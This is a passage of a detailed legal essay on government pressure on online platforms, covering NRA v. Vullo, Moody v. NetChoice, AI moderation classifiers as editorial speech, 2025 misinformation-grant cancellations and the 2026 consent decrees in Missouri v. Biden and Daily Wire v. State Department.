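Kennedy and his non-profit, Children's Health Defense, had brought their own suit using the evidence from *Missouri*. The suit tested how far *Murthy* reached, because officials had singled Kennedy out. A Fifth Circuit panel said in 2024 that he and the group had "perhaps stronger" grounds for standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Suit Claiming Online Censorship Sent Back to Trial Court*. Judge Doughty then found that Kennedy and the group had standing.

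A different Fifth Circuit panel reversed him that November in *Kennedy v. Biden* (2024). The group's chief executive had testified that Facebook's parent company and YouTube removed it in August and September 2021 and had never let it back. The judges treated this much as *Murthy* had treated Hines's evidence. They reasoned that even if officials had caused the removals, nothing showed that they were still applying pressure, and the platforms could continue the bans on their own. Kennedy's presidential campaign also complained of restrictions on its posts but could not connect any of them to an official. Under this reasoning, an account owner may have no right to an injunction even when a platform's refusal to restore the account is a lasting effect of official pressure.

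Children's Health Defense had also sued Meta. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Children's Health Defense v. Meta*, holding that Meta had enforced its own policy and was not a state actor. The judges cited *Murthy* for the point that platforms have their own reasons to moderate content. One judge dissented in part and would have let a First Amendment claim for an injunction against Meta proceed. *Missouri v. Biden* went back to Louisiana, where the plaintiffs could look for better evidence of standing, and the parties settled it in 2026.

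## The Supreme Court on coercion and on platforms' own speech, 2024

The Supreme Court did not decide in *Murthy* what officials may ask of a platform, but it had answered much of that question four weeks earlier in a case about insurance. That case, *NRA v. Vullo*, concerned threats to the companies a speaker depends on. On 30 May 2024, all nine justices agreed that a New York regulator violated the First Amendment if the National Rifle Association's (NRA's) allegations against her were true. On 1 July, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about laws that tell platforms what to carry, a majority described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own speech.

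### The meetings, the letters and the fines

Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. The NRA, which campaigns against gun control, offered its members insurance that Lockton administered and that Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote. One policy, Carry Guard, covered people who injured or killed someone with a gun, even intentionally. In September 2017 a gun-control group complained about Carry Guard to Manhattan prosecutors, who told Vullo's department. Her investigators found that the policy unlawfully insured intentional crimes and that the NRA was promoting it without a licence. The NRA later conceded that the policies were illegal.

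The case reached the Supreme Court before anyone had tested the evidence, so Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024), in *National Rifle Association of America v. Maria T. Vullo*, took the NRA's account of the following events as true. On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 students and staff at a school in Parkland, Florida, and many people were angry at the NRA. Eleven days later Lockton's chairman, sounding distraught, telephoned the NRA to say the company would cut all ties because it feared losing its New York licence.

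On 27 February Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's. She raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA, in a market where groups such as the New York State Bar Association offered similar policies. According to the NRA, she said her department would be less interested in those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to do so.

On 19 April Vullo sent almost identical letters to insurers and other financial institutions, encouraging them to review any relationship with the NRA and take "prompt actions" to manage their "reputational risks". In a press release the same day, she urged them to join the companies that had already dropped the NRA. Within three weeks, Lockton and Chubb settled with her department for $7 million and $1.3 million, and Lloyd's announced that it was ending its NRA business. Lockton and Chubb could still sell the NRA corporate insurance,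 but they promised to stop providing NRA-endorsed policies for its members, even lawful ones. Lloyd's paid $5 million that December.

### What counts as a threat

The NRA sued, and in 2022 the Second Circuit ruled for Vullo. The Supreme Court reversed. Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly allege that a reasonable person could take the official's conduct, viewed in context, as a threat of adverse government action, and that the official aimed to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

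Several appeals courts use four factors to identify a threat. The Supreme Court accepted these factors as a guide but applied them very differently from the Second Circuit.

| Factor | Second Circuit, 2022 | Supreme Court, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | The letters were even-handed and meant to persuade | On official letterhead, Vullo singled out gun groups and called for prompt action |
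| Regulatory power | Vullo was carrying out her regulatory duties | She could investigate, bring charges and extract fines, so companies felt less free to refuse |
| Whether the recipient took it as a threat | Some readers may have felt threatened, but the words were not coercive | Lloyd's agreed at the meeting, and its board minutes called the gun issue a "regulatory, legal[,] and compliance matter" |
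| Mention of consequences | The letters mentioned no investigation or penalty | She had offered Lloyd's leniency on other violations, and a threat need not be explicit |

The Second Circuit had judged the letters and the meeting separately. Sotomayor read them together, interpreting a polite letter in April partly in light of a private offer in February. This reasoning fits Lloyd's, which was at the meeting, but is less convincing for the many banks and insurers that received the letters and were not there, though some of them may have known about the investigation. Justice Neil Gorsuch added in a short concurrence that the four factors are only guideposts, and that judges who apply them one by one may miss the threat.

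Sotomayor thought Vullo's offer to Lloyd's could be coercive even though it was, on its face, a favour. Borrowing from the federal government's brief, she wrote that the Constitution treats an official who promises to "look the other way" the same as one who threatens to prosecute.

A hypothetical case shows why a reward and a threat are hard to separate. Suppose a company could be fined $5 million for old violations, and the chance that the regulator would pursue them is normally one in five, so the expected cost is $1 million. An official promises to drop the matter if the company cuts off a customer, and hints that refusing will raise the chance to three in five, which raises the expected cost to $3 million. Complying therefore saves the company an expected $3 million. An economist might call $1 million of that a reward and $2 million a threat, but the company can't make that division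 because it doesn't know how likely the regulator was to act before the offer.

Platforms receive offers like this too. For example, an official reviewing a merger might hint at quick approval if the platform lowers its threshold for removing misinformation. Sotomayor did not ask whether Vullo's offer had overwhelmed Lloyd's, although Watford had written a year earlier, in *O'Handley*, that incentives make a private decision the state's own only if they overwhelm the company.

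Vullo had three main defences:

- She argued that the insurance was illegal. Sotomayor replied that a regulator may pursue real violations, but not in order to punish a customer's opinions.
- She argued that writing insurance is not speech. Sotomayor answered with an image from Posner's opinion in *Backpage*, in which cutting off a website's payments was like killing a person by cutting off the oxygen. The NRA needed insurance and banking to spread its message.
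- She argued that officials would become afraid to speak. Sotomayor answered that they may still condemn any group as forcefully as they like.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but warned that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. She would have asked how the pressure on insurers harmed the NRA's speech, since nobody had told a printer to stop producing its magazine. She thought the case fitted better as a retaliation claim, in which the plaintiff must show that speech motivated the official, and the official can respond that the penalty would have come anyway. That defence could matter a great deal to a regulator who, like Vullo, had found genuine violations.

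### How far the rule reaches

Lakier reads *Vullo* as categorically barring officials from using threats or promised benefits to get a private company to suppress speech that the officials could not suppress themselves. On her reading, the bar applies regardless of the size of the threat or benefit and whether or not the company gives in.

Her main argument for such a strict rule is practical. Agencies must publish their regulations, but a telephone call may leave no record, so judges can't easily measure how much force an official used. A rule that depended on whether the pressure worked would also help dishonest officials, who could always say that the company had feared its customers and not the government. She accepts that cautious officials may say less, but answers that they can protect themselves by explaining their reasons and stating clearly what powers they do and don't have, as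 CISA did in its messages to platforms.

Lakier draws several further conclusions from the ruling:

- A legislator can coerce. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023) the Ninth Circuit thought Amazon could not reasonably have feared a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren about a book on Covid-19, because one senator has no direct power over it. Lakier would have judges look at what the particular legislator can do, since a committee chair, for example, can call a hearing.
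- A polite request from the FBI is not coercive merely because it comes from the FBI. Here she thinks the Fifth Circuit went too far in *Missouri v. Biden*.
- An official may hold a press conference to denounce a company, but may not privately threaten to hold one unless the company drops a speaker.

This last conclusion is the most doubtful. Sotomayor required a threat of "adverse government action", and a judge might well say that she did not mean criticism, which officials are free to make. Lakier replies that the public can hear and answer a real press conference, but has nothing to answer when a private threat succeeds.

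*Vullo* can also be read much more narrowly. Sotomayor wrote that the Court "does not break new ground". She cited *R.C. Maxwell* and *Kennedy v. Warren* as examples of the usual case-by-case analysis, quoted *Penthouse* to say that criticism without any sanction probably violates nobody's rights, and overruled none of them. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* points out that she also approved the Second Circuit's four factors while rejecting its result. In *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024), the law professor Derek Bambauer calls for a more explicit test that examines the official's threat, the authority that could justify it and the power to carry it out. Lakier concedes that lower courts may confine *Vullo* to its facts.

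The facts leave room for that. Vullo had direct power over the insurers, offered them something valuable and got what she wanted, so the justices did not have to decide about a weak threat, a small benefit or a company that refused. But the wording of the opinion supports Lakier on two of these points. Sotomayor wrote that officials may not "attempt to coerce" private parties, which covers attempts that fail. Under her standard, courts also ask what a reasonable recipient would understand, not whether the recipient could have resisted. *Penthouse* can be consistent with that standard, because the judges there found no threat. *Abu-Jamal* is much harder to reconcile with it, because that decision depended on NPR's freedom to refuse.

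The law is less settled on offers of benefits than on threats. Leniency from a prosecutor is close to a threat, because the company would otherwise face a penalty. A company that refuses a new grant or contract loses nothing it already had, and a separate body of law already governs the conditions that government may attach to its money. On a cautious reading, *Vullo* covers offers to overlook violations and leaves other benefits for later cases.

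### No damages for the NRA

The Supreme Court had decided only that the NRA's complaint described a violation. Vullo could still claim *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had made clear to any reasonable official that the conduct was unlawful. The Second Circuit granted her that immunity in July 2025 (*Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo*), which ended the claim.

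The judges reasoned that the earlier cases had involved either speakers themselves or businesses that carried speech, such as a book distributor, a newspaper and a billboard company. Pressuring an insurer, which does not carry anyone's message, suppresses speech less directly than pressuring a distributor to drop a book, and no binding case had covered it before May 2024. The judges admitted that *Backpage* was a closer call, because the card companies did not publish the advertisements either. They distinguished it because customers needed their cards to buy the advertisements. They also noted that three judges of their own court had got the question wrong in 2022, so it would be odd to expect a regulator to have got it right in 2018.

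Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now* argued that the judges behind this decision had not seriously engaged with the Supreme Court's opinion. The decision fits awkwardly with Sotomayor's claim to be applying a principle from 1963, but an old principle can still be too general for immunity law, which asks whether earlier cases had settled the particular situation. The NRA asked the Supreme Court to hold that obvious violations need no close precedent. The justices declined to hear the case on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. They gave no reasons and none noted a dissent, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reported. After almost eight years, the NRA had won unanimously on the law but received nothing, and no jury had considered whether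 its allegations were true.

The decision gives less protection to a state official who threatens a platform over its users' posts, because platforms carry speech, like the book distributor and the billboard company. Officials can also no longer argue that the law on insurers and other business partners is unclear, at least for threats made after May 2024. But an official who only hints at a threat may still get immunity, and so runs a smaller financial risk than one who threatens openly. In *Zieper v. Metzinger* (2007), FBI agents and police repeatedly contacted a filmmaker about a film he had put online. The Second Circuit thought a jury could find coercion, but it gave the officers immunity because they had been less openly threatening than the Rhode Island commission.

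Federal officials face almost no such risk, because Congress has authorised damages against state officials who violate the First Amendment but not against federal ones. Lakier urges Congress to allow damages against federal officials too. Until it does, people whom federal officials silence will face the same obstacle as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

### A platform's selection as its own speech

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to restrict moderation by large platforms. Texas forbade them to "censor" a post because of its viewpoint, whether by removing, demoting or labelling it. Both states also required platforms to tell users why they had acted on a post. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged the laws before they took effect. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, while the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law and held that moderation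 is "not speech".

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court decisions because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains, neither court had examined everything the laws might cover. The lawyers had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the laws might also reach direct messages and other services. To have a whole law struck down, the challengers had to show that its unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and nobody had made that comparison.

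Justice Elena Kagan then told the lower courts how to approach the main feeds. Florida had tried to make newspapers print replies from candidates they criticised, and Massachusetts had tried to make the organisers of a parade admit a group whose message they did not want. The Court had rejected both attempts because choosing what to include is itself a form of expression. Kagan applied the same reasoning to platforms, which write rules about what they disfavour and build algorithms to carry out those rules, producing a distinctive feed. She said it did not matter that platforms accept nearly everything, since the parade organisers had also turned away very few groups.

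Texas hurt its position by saying openly that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the big platforms. Kagan accepted that people are right to want access to many views, but she held that a government may not pursue this by overriding a private speaker's choices to suit its own idea of balance. The Texas law would fail even the more lenient of the two tests courts usually apply to speech restrictions.

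Five justices joined this part of the opinion in full. Justice Alito, writing for himself and two others, agreed only that the cases should return to the lower courts, and dismissed Kagan's discussion of the feeds as non-binding. He complained that the platforms had revealed little about how their algorithms worked, which made it hard to say what the platforms were expressing. The Court did not decide whether states could require platforms to explain removals. The court that blocked Florida's version of this requirement had worried about platforms having to explain millions of decisions a day, while the Fifth Circuit thought they could simply expand their existing appeals process. The question matters for jawboning because users might learn from an explanation which rule or model had removed their posts.

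*Moody* concerned laws, but it also affects informal pressure. Lakier argues that if a state may not order a platform to carry a post, an official may not threaten the platform into carrying it. She cites examples from both parties. Aides to President Richard Nixon pressed television networks for friendlier coverage. In 2020 President Trump accused social media companies of silencing conservatives and threatened to "strongly regulate" them or close them down. The *Missouri* plaintiffs accused Biden's officials of pushing platforms to promote the administration's health messages. Few people besides the platform could challenge such pressure in court, since a user whose post stays up has lost nothing. The platform would not have to link the pressure to any particular post, because a threat to its editorial freedom is a sufficient injury.

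### When no person chooses

Kagan's reasoning depends on platforms having rules of their own. In a footnote, she set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do and give them what they seem to want, without regard to any independent standard. A feed that shows more cat videos to people who watch them may express only a prediction about what those people want to see.

Justice Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, took this further in a concurrence. She thought the First Amendment would protect a platform's decision to remove posts that support a certain candidate, even if its staff wrote an algorithm to find and delete them without human review. In a passage quoted by The Nation (2024), she was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to take down anything hateful. If a language model works out what counts as hateful, it is unclear whether any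 person has decided to exclude the post. Alito raised a related doubt about systems whose decisions their own programmers cannot explain.

A platform that tells a language model only to remove "hateful" content can still argue that it has made an editorial choice. A newspaper editor who tells an assistant to throw out hateful letters has made one, even though the assistant judges each letter. But the assistant is a person with opinions and constitutional rights, and a language model has no such rights, at least under current law. The platform's protection may depend largely on how fully its instruction describes what it wants. A model that applies twenty pages of Meta's Community Standards is close to the algorithm Barrett considered protected, while one given only the word "hateful" has to decide nearly every difficult case from its training.

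Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the justices clearly protected only curation that enforces a platform's content rules (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, 2024). On his reading, a platform seeking protection for any other kind of ranking has to prove that the ranking is expressive.

Lower courts have since moved in different directions:

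- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had copied a dangerous "challenge" in a video that TikTok recommended to her. The Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to treat the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, and concluded that Section 230, which covers other people's content, did not protect it.
- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), about a California law on "addictive" feeds for children, the Ninth Circuit declined to treat all personalised feeds as expressive. It thought the answer depended on how each platform's algorithm works.
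- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's death. A federal trial judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

*Anderson* shows that this protection may weaken platforms' defense under Section 230. A company that calls its feed its own speech when it challenges a Texas law will find it harder to call the same feed other people's speech when a parent sues. Many courts, however, have read Section 230 to protect editorial decisions, so the two positions are not strictly inconsistent, and other circuits may not follow *Anderson*.

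*Garcia* concerned text that a model writes, which raises a different problem from the removal of a user's post. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should generally protect such text, mainly because users have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that nobody speaks when a model produces text, since companies design models to be able to produce almost any text. Salib's argument is stronger for a general model answering an unexpected question than for one trained by its makers to take a particular position. The argument from users' rights does not require a speaker, so it is the safer basis for resisting a government that wants to dictate a chatbot's answers.

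### Three ways to get a classifier

Suppose a state passes a law like Texas's, and a platform's classifier removes a harsh post about immigration as hate speech. Whether the First Amendment protects the removal may depend on where the classifier came from.

If the company built the classifier, the case is fairly easy. Its staff wrote a policy that bans attacks on people for their nationality but allows criticism of immigration law. They labelled examples and set the threshold. The state would probably fail if it objected that nobody chose to exclude this post because the policy allowed it and the classifier made a mistake. The company knew that any threshold would produce some mistakes and decided how many to tolerate, which is an editorial judgement about the feed as a whole.

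A ready-made classifier is harder to judge. The supplier defined "hateful" and trained the model, and the platform bought access and left the threshold unchanged. Newspapers also buy columns and comic strips from outside, but they still choose to print them. The platform would have a good argument if it had compared several products, tested this one on its own posts and reversed decisions it disliked. Without such steps, it would be close to the owners in Barrett's example who hand over the reins. Small platforms, which can't afford to build or test much, could therefore have less protection than Meta. *Vullo* helps them in a different way. An official who threatened the supplier to change what the platform removes would be doing what Vullo allegedly did with the insurers, even though the supplier publishes nothing.

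The third platform gets its classifier free from a state agency. If it tests the model, sets its own threshold and can stop using it at any time, its choice is much the same as that of the platform that buys a classifier. A law requiring the platform to use the state's model would fail under *Moody*, because the state would be replacing the platform's judgment about its feed with its own. An official who offered to drop an investigation if the platform adopted the model would be making the same kind of offer that New York's insurance regulator allegedly made to Lloyd's in *NRA v. Vullo*.

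The classifier may also change after the platform adopts it. Suppose the agency retrains the model every month, and the platform installs each version without checking what it now removes. In January the model leaves the immigration post up, and in March it takes the post down. No official has made a threat, but nobody at the platform decided on the change. Watford ruled for Twitter in *O'Handley* because the company "never took its hands off the wheel". This platform let the agency decide what to remove, so its claim to be speaking through its feed is weak, and a user has a much better argument that the removal was the state's own act.

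## Cancelled grants and negotiated settlements, 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress lawful posts under the guise of fighting misinformation. He forbade federal employees to engage in or "facilitate" conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge an American's speech, and forbade agencies to fund such conduct.

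The First Amendment already prohibited unconstitutional censorship, so the ban itself added little. But the word "facilitate" gave agencies a reason to go through their grants, because paying for a classifier might count as helping someone else to censor. Trump also told the Attorney General to investigate the government's conduct "over the last 4 years" and recommend remedies. Those four years were Biden's term. They left out 2020, when platforms suppressed the story about Hunter Biden's laptop after FBI warnings under Trump. The order gives nobody a right to sue. Experts worried that the administration would use it to punish civil servants and researchers who study propaganda, according to WBHM's *A White House order claims to end 'censorship.' What does that mean?*

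### The end of the funding

Congress declined to renew funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center in late 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor office the following April. He announced the closure in The Federalist, which was suing his department over the center, and wrote that the department had been complicit in censoring Americans. *Sec'y of State Marco Rubio Admits State Dept. Part of Censorship Industrial* (2025), a press release from the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), describes the announcement. NCLA represented The Federalist and its fellow plaintiff, The Daily Wire. In September, a senior official told The Daily Wire that the department was dismantling what remained of the center, NCLA (2025) reported.

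The National Science Foundation changed its priorities in April 2025 under Sethuraman Panchanathan, the director who had told senators that it did not engage in censorship. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) rules out research that has "the goal of combating" misinformation and "could be used to infringe" Americans' speech rights. This goes further than Trump's order, which covers conduct that *would* violate the Constitution, because somebody *could* misuse almost any misinformation classifier.

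NSF then cancelled grants in weekly batches. The first covered more than 400 grants worth about $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Nearly two dozen of them concerned disinformation, election security or other computer-security work. By 25 April the total had passed 1,000, according to a union list described by the American Institute of Physics. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, *New York Times*, 2025) reported that it had exceeded 1,400 by mid-May, worth over $1 billion. Most of the cancelled projects concerned diversity, and scores concerned online content. The National Institutes of Health cancelled at least a dozen more grants on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including studies of how such claims undermine cancer and HIV treatment.

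Officials argued that such research had led to the censorship of conservatives. Myers found no evidence that any of the cancelled studies had done so, and none of the grant abstracts that the *Times* reviewed called for removing content. A team at the Rochester Institute of Technology wanted to detect videos faked with AI, and one at Boston University sought ways to encourage users to check their sources before posting. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for helping people get around censorship in China. He suspected that someone had seen the word "censorship" and assumed the worst.

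### Is cancelling research a speech violation?

In Moynihan's newsletter post *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*, a former NSF official who had overseen some of this work argued that the campaign against it was itself censorship. Academic research is protected speech, and cancelling a grant because of a scientist's opinions penalizes the scientist for holding them. It may also lead other researchers to avoid the subject.

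The leading test of this argument concerns diversity research. In June 2025, six University of California researchers sued over grants that NSF and two other agencies had cancelled by form letter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the agencies to restore the money in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), writing that numerous grants had been terminated for "researching forbidden topics". Eleven months later, the Ninth Circuit upheld half of that order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026).

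The researchers who kept their injunction had lost grants because of Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The judges found that the agencies had picked out individual grants, whatever programme had funded them, solely because the recipients seemed to hold views the government disliked. That was probably unconstitutional *viewpoint discrimination*, which means treating people differently because of the opinions they express. The other researchers had argued that a form letter with no specific reason was arbitrary, but they lost because the judges saw this as a contract claim for money, which a federal law called the Tucker Act keeps out of ordinary trial courts.

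The government asked the Supreme Court to review the First Amendment ruling. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* relies on *Rust v. Sullivan* and *NEA v. Finley*, which let officials choose what to subsidise. It points out that NSF must choose among proposals because it funds only about one in five, and that new presidents always bring new priorities, as Biden did when he told agencies to favour projects that advanced racial equity. The Court warned in *Finley* against using subsidies to penalise disfavoured views, but the government reads that warning as covering only conditions that reach outside the funded project.

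This reply is strong when an agency is choosing among new applications, but weaker when the agency has already judged a project worth funding and then goes back through its files for objectionable opinions. The trial judge gave another answer, that the government may pay for speech to advance its own message but these cancellations did not advance one.

Misinformation researchers can't rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling alone, because it was based on the DEI orders and not the censorship order. They would first have to show that NSF had rejected a viewpoint, not just a topic. NSF's wording helps them, because it excludes work that aims to combat misinformation but would still allow a study arguing that platforms remove too much. NSF could answer, citing *Rust*, that a project's goal is part of what it is paying for. Wustrow's complaint is different. If an official misread the title of his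 grant, the cancellation was careless, and the Ninth Circuit thought challenges to careless cancellations belonged in another court.

The government's argument also weakens part of the case against Track F, the NSF programme that House Republicans had attacked for favouring one side. If an agency may stop funding research because of its viewpoint, an earlier administration was equally free to fund research for the same reason.

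### The *Missouri v. Biden* decree

A *consent decree* is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The parties to *Missouri v. Biden* signed theirs on 23 March 2026, and the court entered it two days later, according to *VINDICATION* by the ACLJ, a conservative legal group. The table lists the main terms of the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana.

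| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Officials bound | The Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, with their employees and agents |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube |
| Speakers protected | Jill Hines, Jim Hoft, Dr Aaron Kheriaty, and Missouri and Louisiana officials or agencies acting officially |
| Forbidden | Threatening legal, regulatory or economic punishment unless a platform removes or reduces these speakers' protected posts, "including through altering their algorithms"; unilaterally directing or vetoing moderation decisions |
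| Still lawful | Giving platforms information they may use as they wish; calling posts wrong or inaccurate, without a threat |
| Duration | Ten years |
| Enforcement | 15 business days' notice, then a court order to remove, retract or void the offending statement |

The decree oddly leaves out the White House and the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit had found probably coerced platforms, but binds the CDC and CISA, about which the court had made no such finding. Jay Bhattacharya had withdrawn as a plaintiff to run the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he was suing, and Martin Kulldorff had left the case for a job in the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH.

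The parties agree in one general paragraph that "the Government", with no list of agencies, may not threaten social media companies in this way, and in another that calling speech "misinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection. Both points were already law, and the court can enforce only the narrower ban. There is also an exception for threats authorised by the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or a court order.

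The ban covers threats of punishment but does not mention rewards. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court treated an offer to overlook violations as potentially coercive, so a judge might well read "threaten" to include such an offer. An official who hinted at a new contract would be much less likely to be found in violation.

The decree's limit to a few speakers is also hard to apply to a classifier. Suppose a CDC official threatens Facebook with an investigation unless it lowers its removal threshold for posts about vaccines from 0.9 to 0.7. Hines could complain that the new threshold will catch some of her posts. But the decree protects only the plaintiffs' content, so Facebook might exempt her account and apply the lower threshold to everyone else. Other users would have to bring their own suits and prove standing themselves. If Facebook had already removed one of Hines's posts, the court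 could make the CDC withdraw the threat but could not make Facebook restore the post.

### The *Daily Wire* theory

In *Daily Wire v. State Department*, two conservative outlets and the state of Texas argued that the government was responsible for private ratings it had not directly bought. The Global Engagement Center had given prizes and publicity to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index for work on foreign propaganda. Both separately sold advertisers ratings in which they labelled the outlets unreliable or risky, and the outlets claimed to have lost money and readers as a result.

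The plaintiffs offered two links between the public money and the private ratings. First, money is fungible, so a grant for one part of a firm's work frees other funds for the rest. Second, official publicity for a firm may help it sell all its products. The funding link was weak because the prizes were small and *Rendell-Baker* held that even a school that relied almost entirely on public funds made its own decisions. Publicity could plausibly have helped the ratings business more, but a government is normally free to praise a product, so the plaintiffs' stronger causal argument relied on conduct that was easier to defend in law.

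Their lawyers also found evidence of a more direct connection. According to The Federalist's *Government-Funded Censor Told State Dept. Its Testing Wouldn't Focus On U.S. Audiences* (2026), center staff told a State Department official that a platform for testing tools "will NOT focus on US audiences", but then funded a trial targeting The Blaze, a Texas-based outlet. If that account is accurate, the center paid for work on an American outlet, and the question of fungible money does not arise for that trial. It would still not show that The Blaze lost any readers because of the trial, and The Blaze was not a plaintiff.

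Judge Jeremy Kernodle refused to dismiss the case and let the plaintiffs collect evidence. He never ruled on whether their theory was correct, because the parties settled.

### What the State Department promised

Kernodle signed U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026) on 8 April, and it runs until 31 January 2036. It binds only the State Department and its employees, contractors and agents, who promise:

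- not to use software to knowingly suppress, demonetise or downgrade the protected speech of Americans or domestic media outlets;
- not to ask or recommend that anyone else do so;
- not to fund, promote or help develop a fact-checking, credibility-rating, counter-propaganda or media-literacy tool that is marketed or intended for that purpose, or for fact-checking such speech;
- not to work with foreign governments or non-governmental organisations to the same end;
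- not to feature such tools on the department's website or circulate assessments of them.

The promise not to recommend goes well beyond what the First Amendment requires. Under *O'Handley*, an official may ask a platform to act on a post as long as the request carries no threat. Under the decree, a State Department official may not suggest, even politely, that a platform run a classifier to suppress Americans' lawful posts. The official may still criticise those posts and encourage "self-restraint of speech".

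The parties' unusual definition of "fact checking" covers tools that discredit statements because of political opinion, missing context, absent dissenting views or a failure to follow a particular journalistic method. It excludes crowdsourced systems such as X's Community Notes, tools that merely confirm authenticity or provenance, and the government's own speech. The definition begins "includes, i.e.", which leaves it unclear whether the list is complete, since "includes" suggests examples and "i.e." suggests a full list. If the list is complete, a tool that reports only that a statement is factually wrong might not count as fact-checking.

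The Daily Wire and The Federalist get extra protection. The bans on featuring tools and sharing assessments depend on a tool's purpose for other outlets, but for these two it is enough that the tool has the effect of fact-checking or downgrading them. The department also promised to try to get old promotional material taken offline, including the account for Disinfo Cloud, the center's directory of tools.

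The department may still work against foreign threats. It may use and develop tools internally to identify them, assess tools that incidentally reach Americans' speech, and cooperate with other countries. It may also recommend tools that help users judge the origin or truth of content from foreign governments and organisations. If it funds a tool to counter foreign threats, the grant must forbid intentional use on domestic speech and require reasonable efforts to avoid accidental use, which might include *geofencing* (limiting where a tool works).

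It is hard to keep a model that scores text within that boundary. Suppose the State Department funds a classifier that detects a false Russian claim about American laboratories, and a podcaster in Ohio repeats the claim in the same words. The classifier will give both versions the same score. Geofencing might switch the tool off for users in the United States, but a German platform could still demote the podcaster's post for its German readers. The grant terms would probably allow that demotion if the recipient had made reasonable efforts to prevent it, although the department itself could not ask for it.

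Enforcement is slow. The plaintiffs must first report a violation to the department, which has at least 60 business days to investigate and reply with documents. They then have 30 business days to object, and the department has another 30 to fix the problem. They can go back to the judge only after these steps, which may take about 24 weeks in all. The department must also send the two outlets a signed letter each year confirming that it has complied, and train its staff and grantees in 2030 and 2035.

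### Which tools the terms would forbid

The decree does not restrict NSF or the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, so NSF could later fund another WiseDex without violating it. The table shows what would happen if the State Department tried to fund the tools that federal agencies supported before 2025.

| Tool | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| WiseDex's database of false claims | Forbidden | The team offered it to platforms for acting on users' posts |
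| Course Correct's dashboard | Probably forbidden | It helps journalists correct Americans' claims, though simple factual corrections may fall outside the definition |
| Co-Insights' tip lines | Probably forbidden | They match domestic messages to fact-checks |
| Search Lit's media-literacy tools | Unclear | The ban depends on whether the purpose is to suppress or fact-check domestic speech |
| DARPA's image forensics | Mostly allowed | Confirming authenticity is exempt, but judging whether a faker meant harm goes further |
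| NewsGuard's and the Global Disinformation Index's ratings of American outlets | Forbidden | They are credibility ratings that advertisers use to decide where to spend |
| The same firms' work on foreign propaganda | Allowed | The grant would need the limits on domestic use |

For most of these tools, the result depends on what the developer says the tool is for. A claim matcher marketed to platforms is forbidden, but the same code marketed for studying Russian broadcasts is not. Regulating purpose is reasonable because almost any text classifier can serve both uses, but it encourages developers to change how they describe their tools. The Track F researchers had already discussed calling their work "non-ideological".

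NSF's cancellations were stricter than the decree in one respect. The agency cancelled grants on deepfakes, although even the terms that The Daily Wire negotiated would allow a tool that only detects whether a video is authentic.

### A defendant that agreed with the plaintiffs

The Justice Department presented both decrees as correcting real abuses. Its *Justice Department Settles Lawsuits Challenging Biden Administration's Alleged Social Media Coercion* (2026) quotes Attorney General Pamela Bondi as saying that Biden's officials had "coerced social media companies". The release cites a Louisiana court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to remove some plaintiffs, but omits that higher courts later reversed the rulings in both cases it covers. One was the suit by Children's Health Defense, the non-profit of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who by then ran the department that includes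 the CDC. In the Justice Department's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden State Department's Alleged Social Media Censorship*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the *Daily Wire* settlement "righting the historic wrong". The plaintiffs agreed, and the Daily Wire's *State Dept Reaches Censorship Settlement With Daily Wire* says the case showed how the center deliberately targeted disfavoured outlets.

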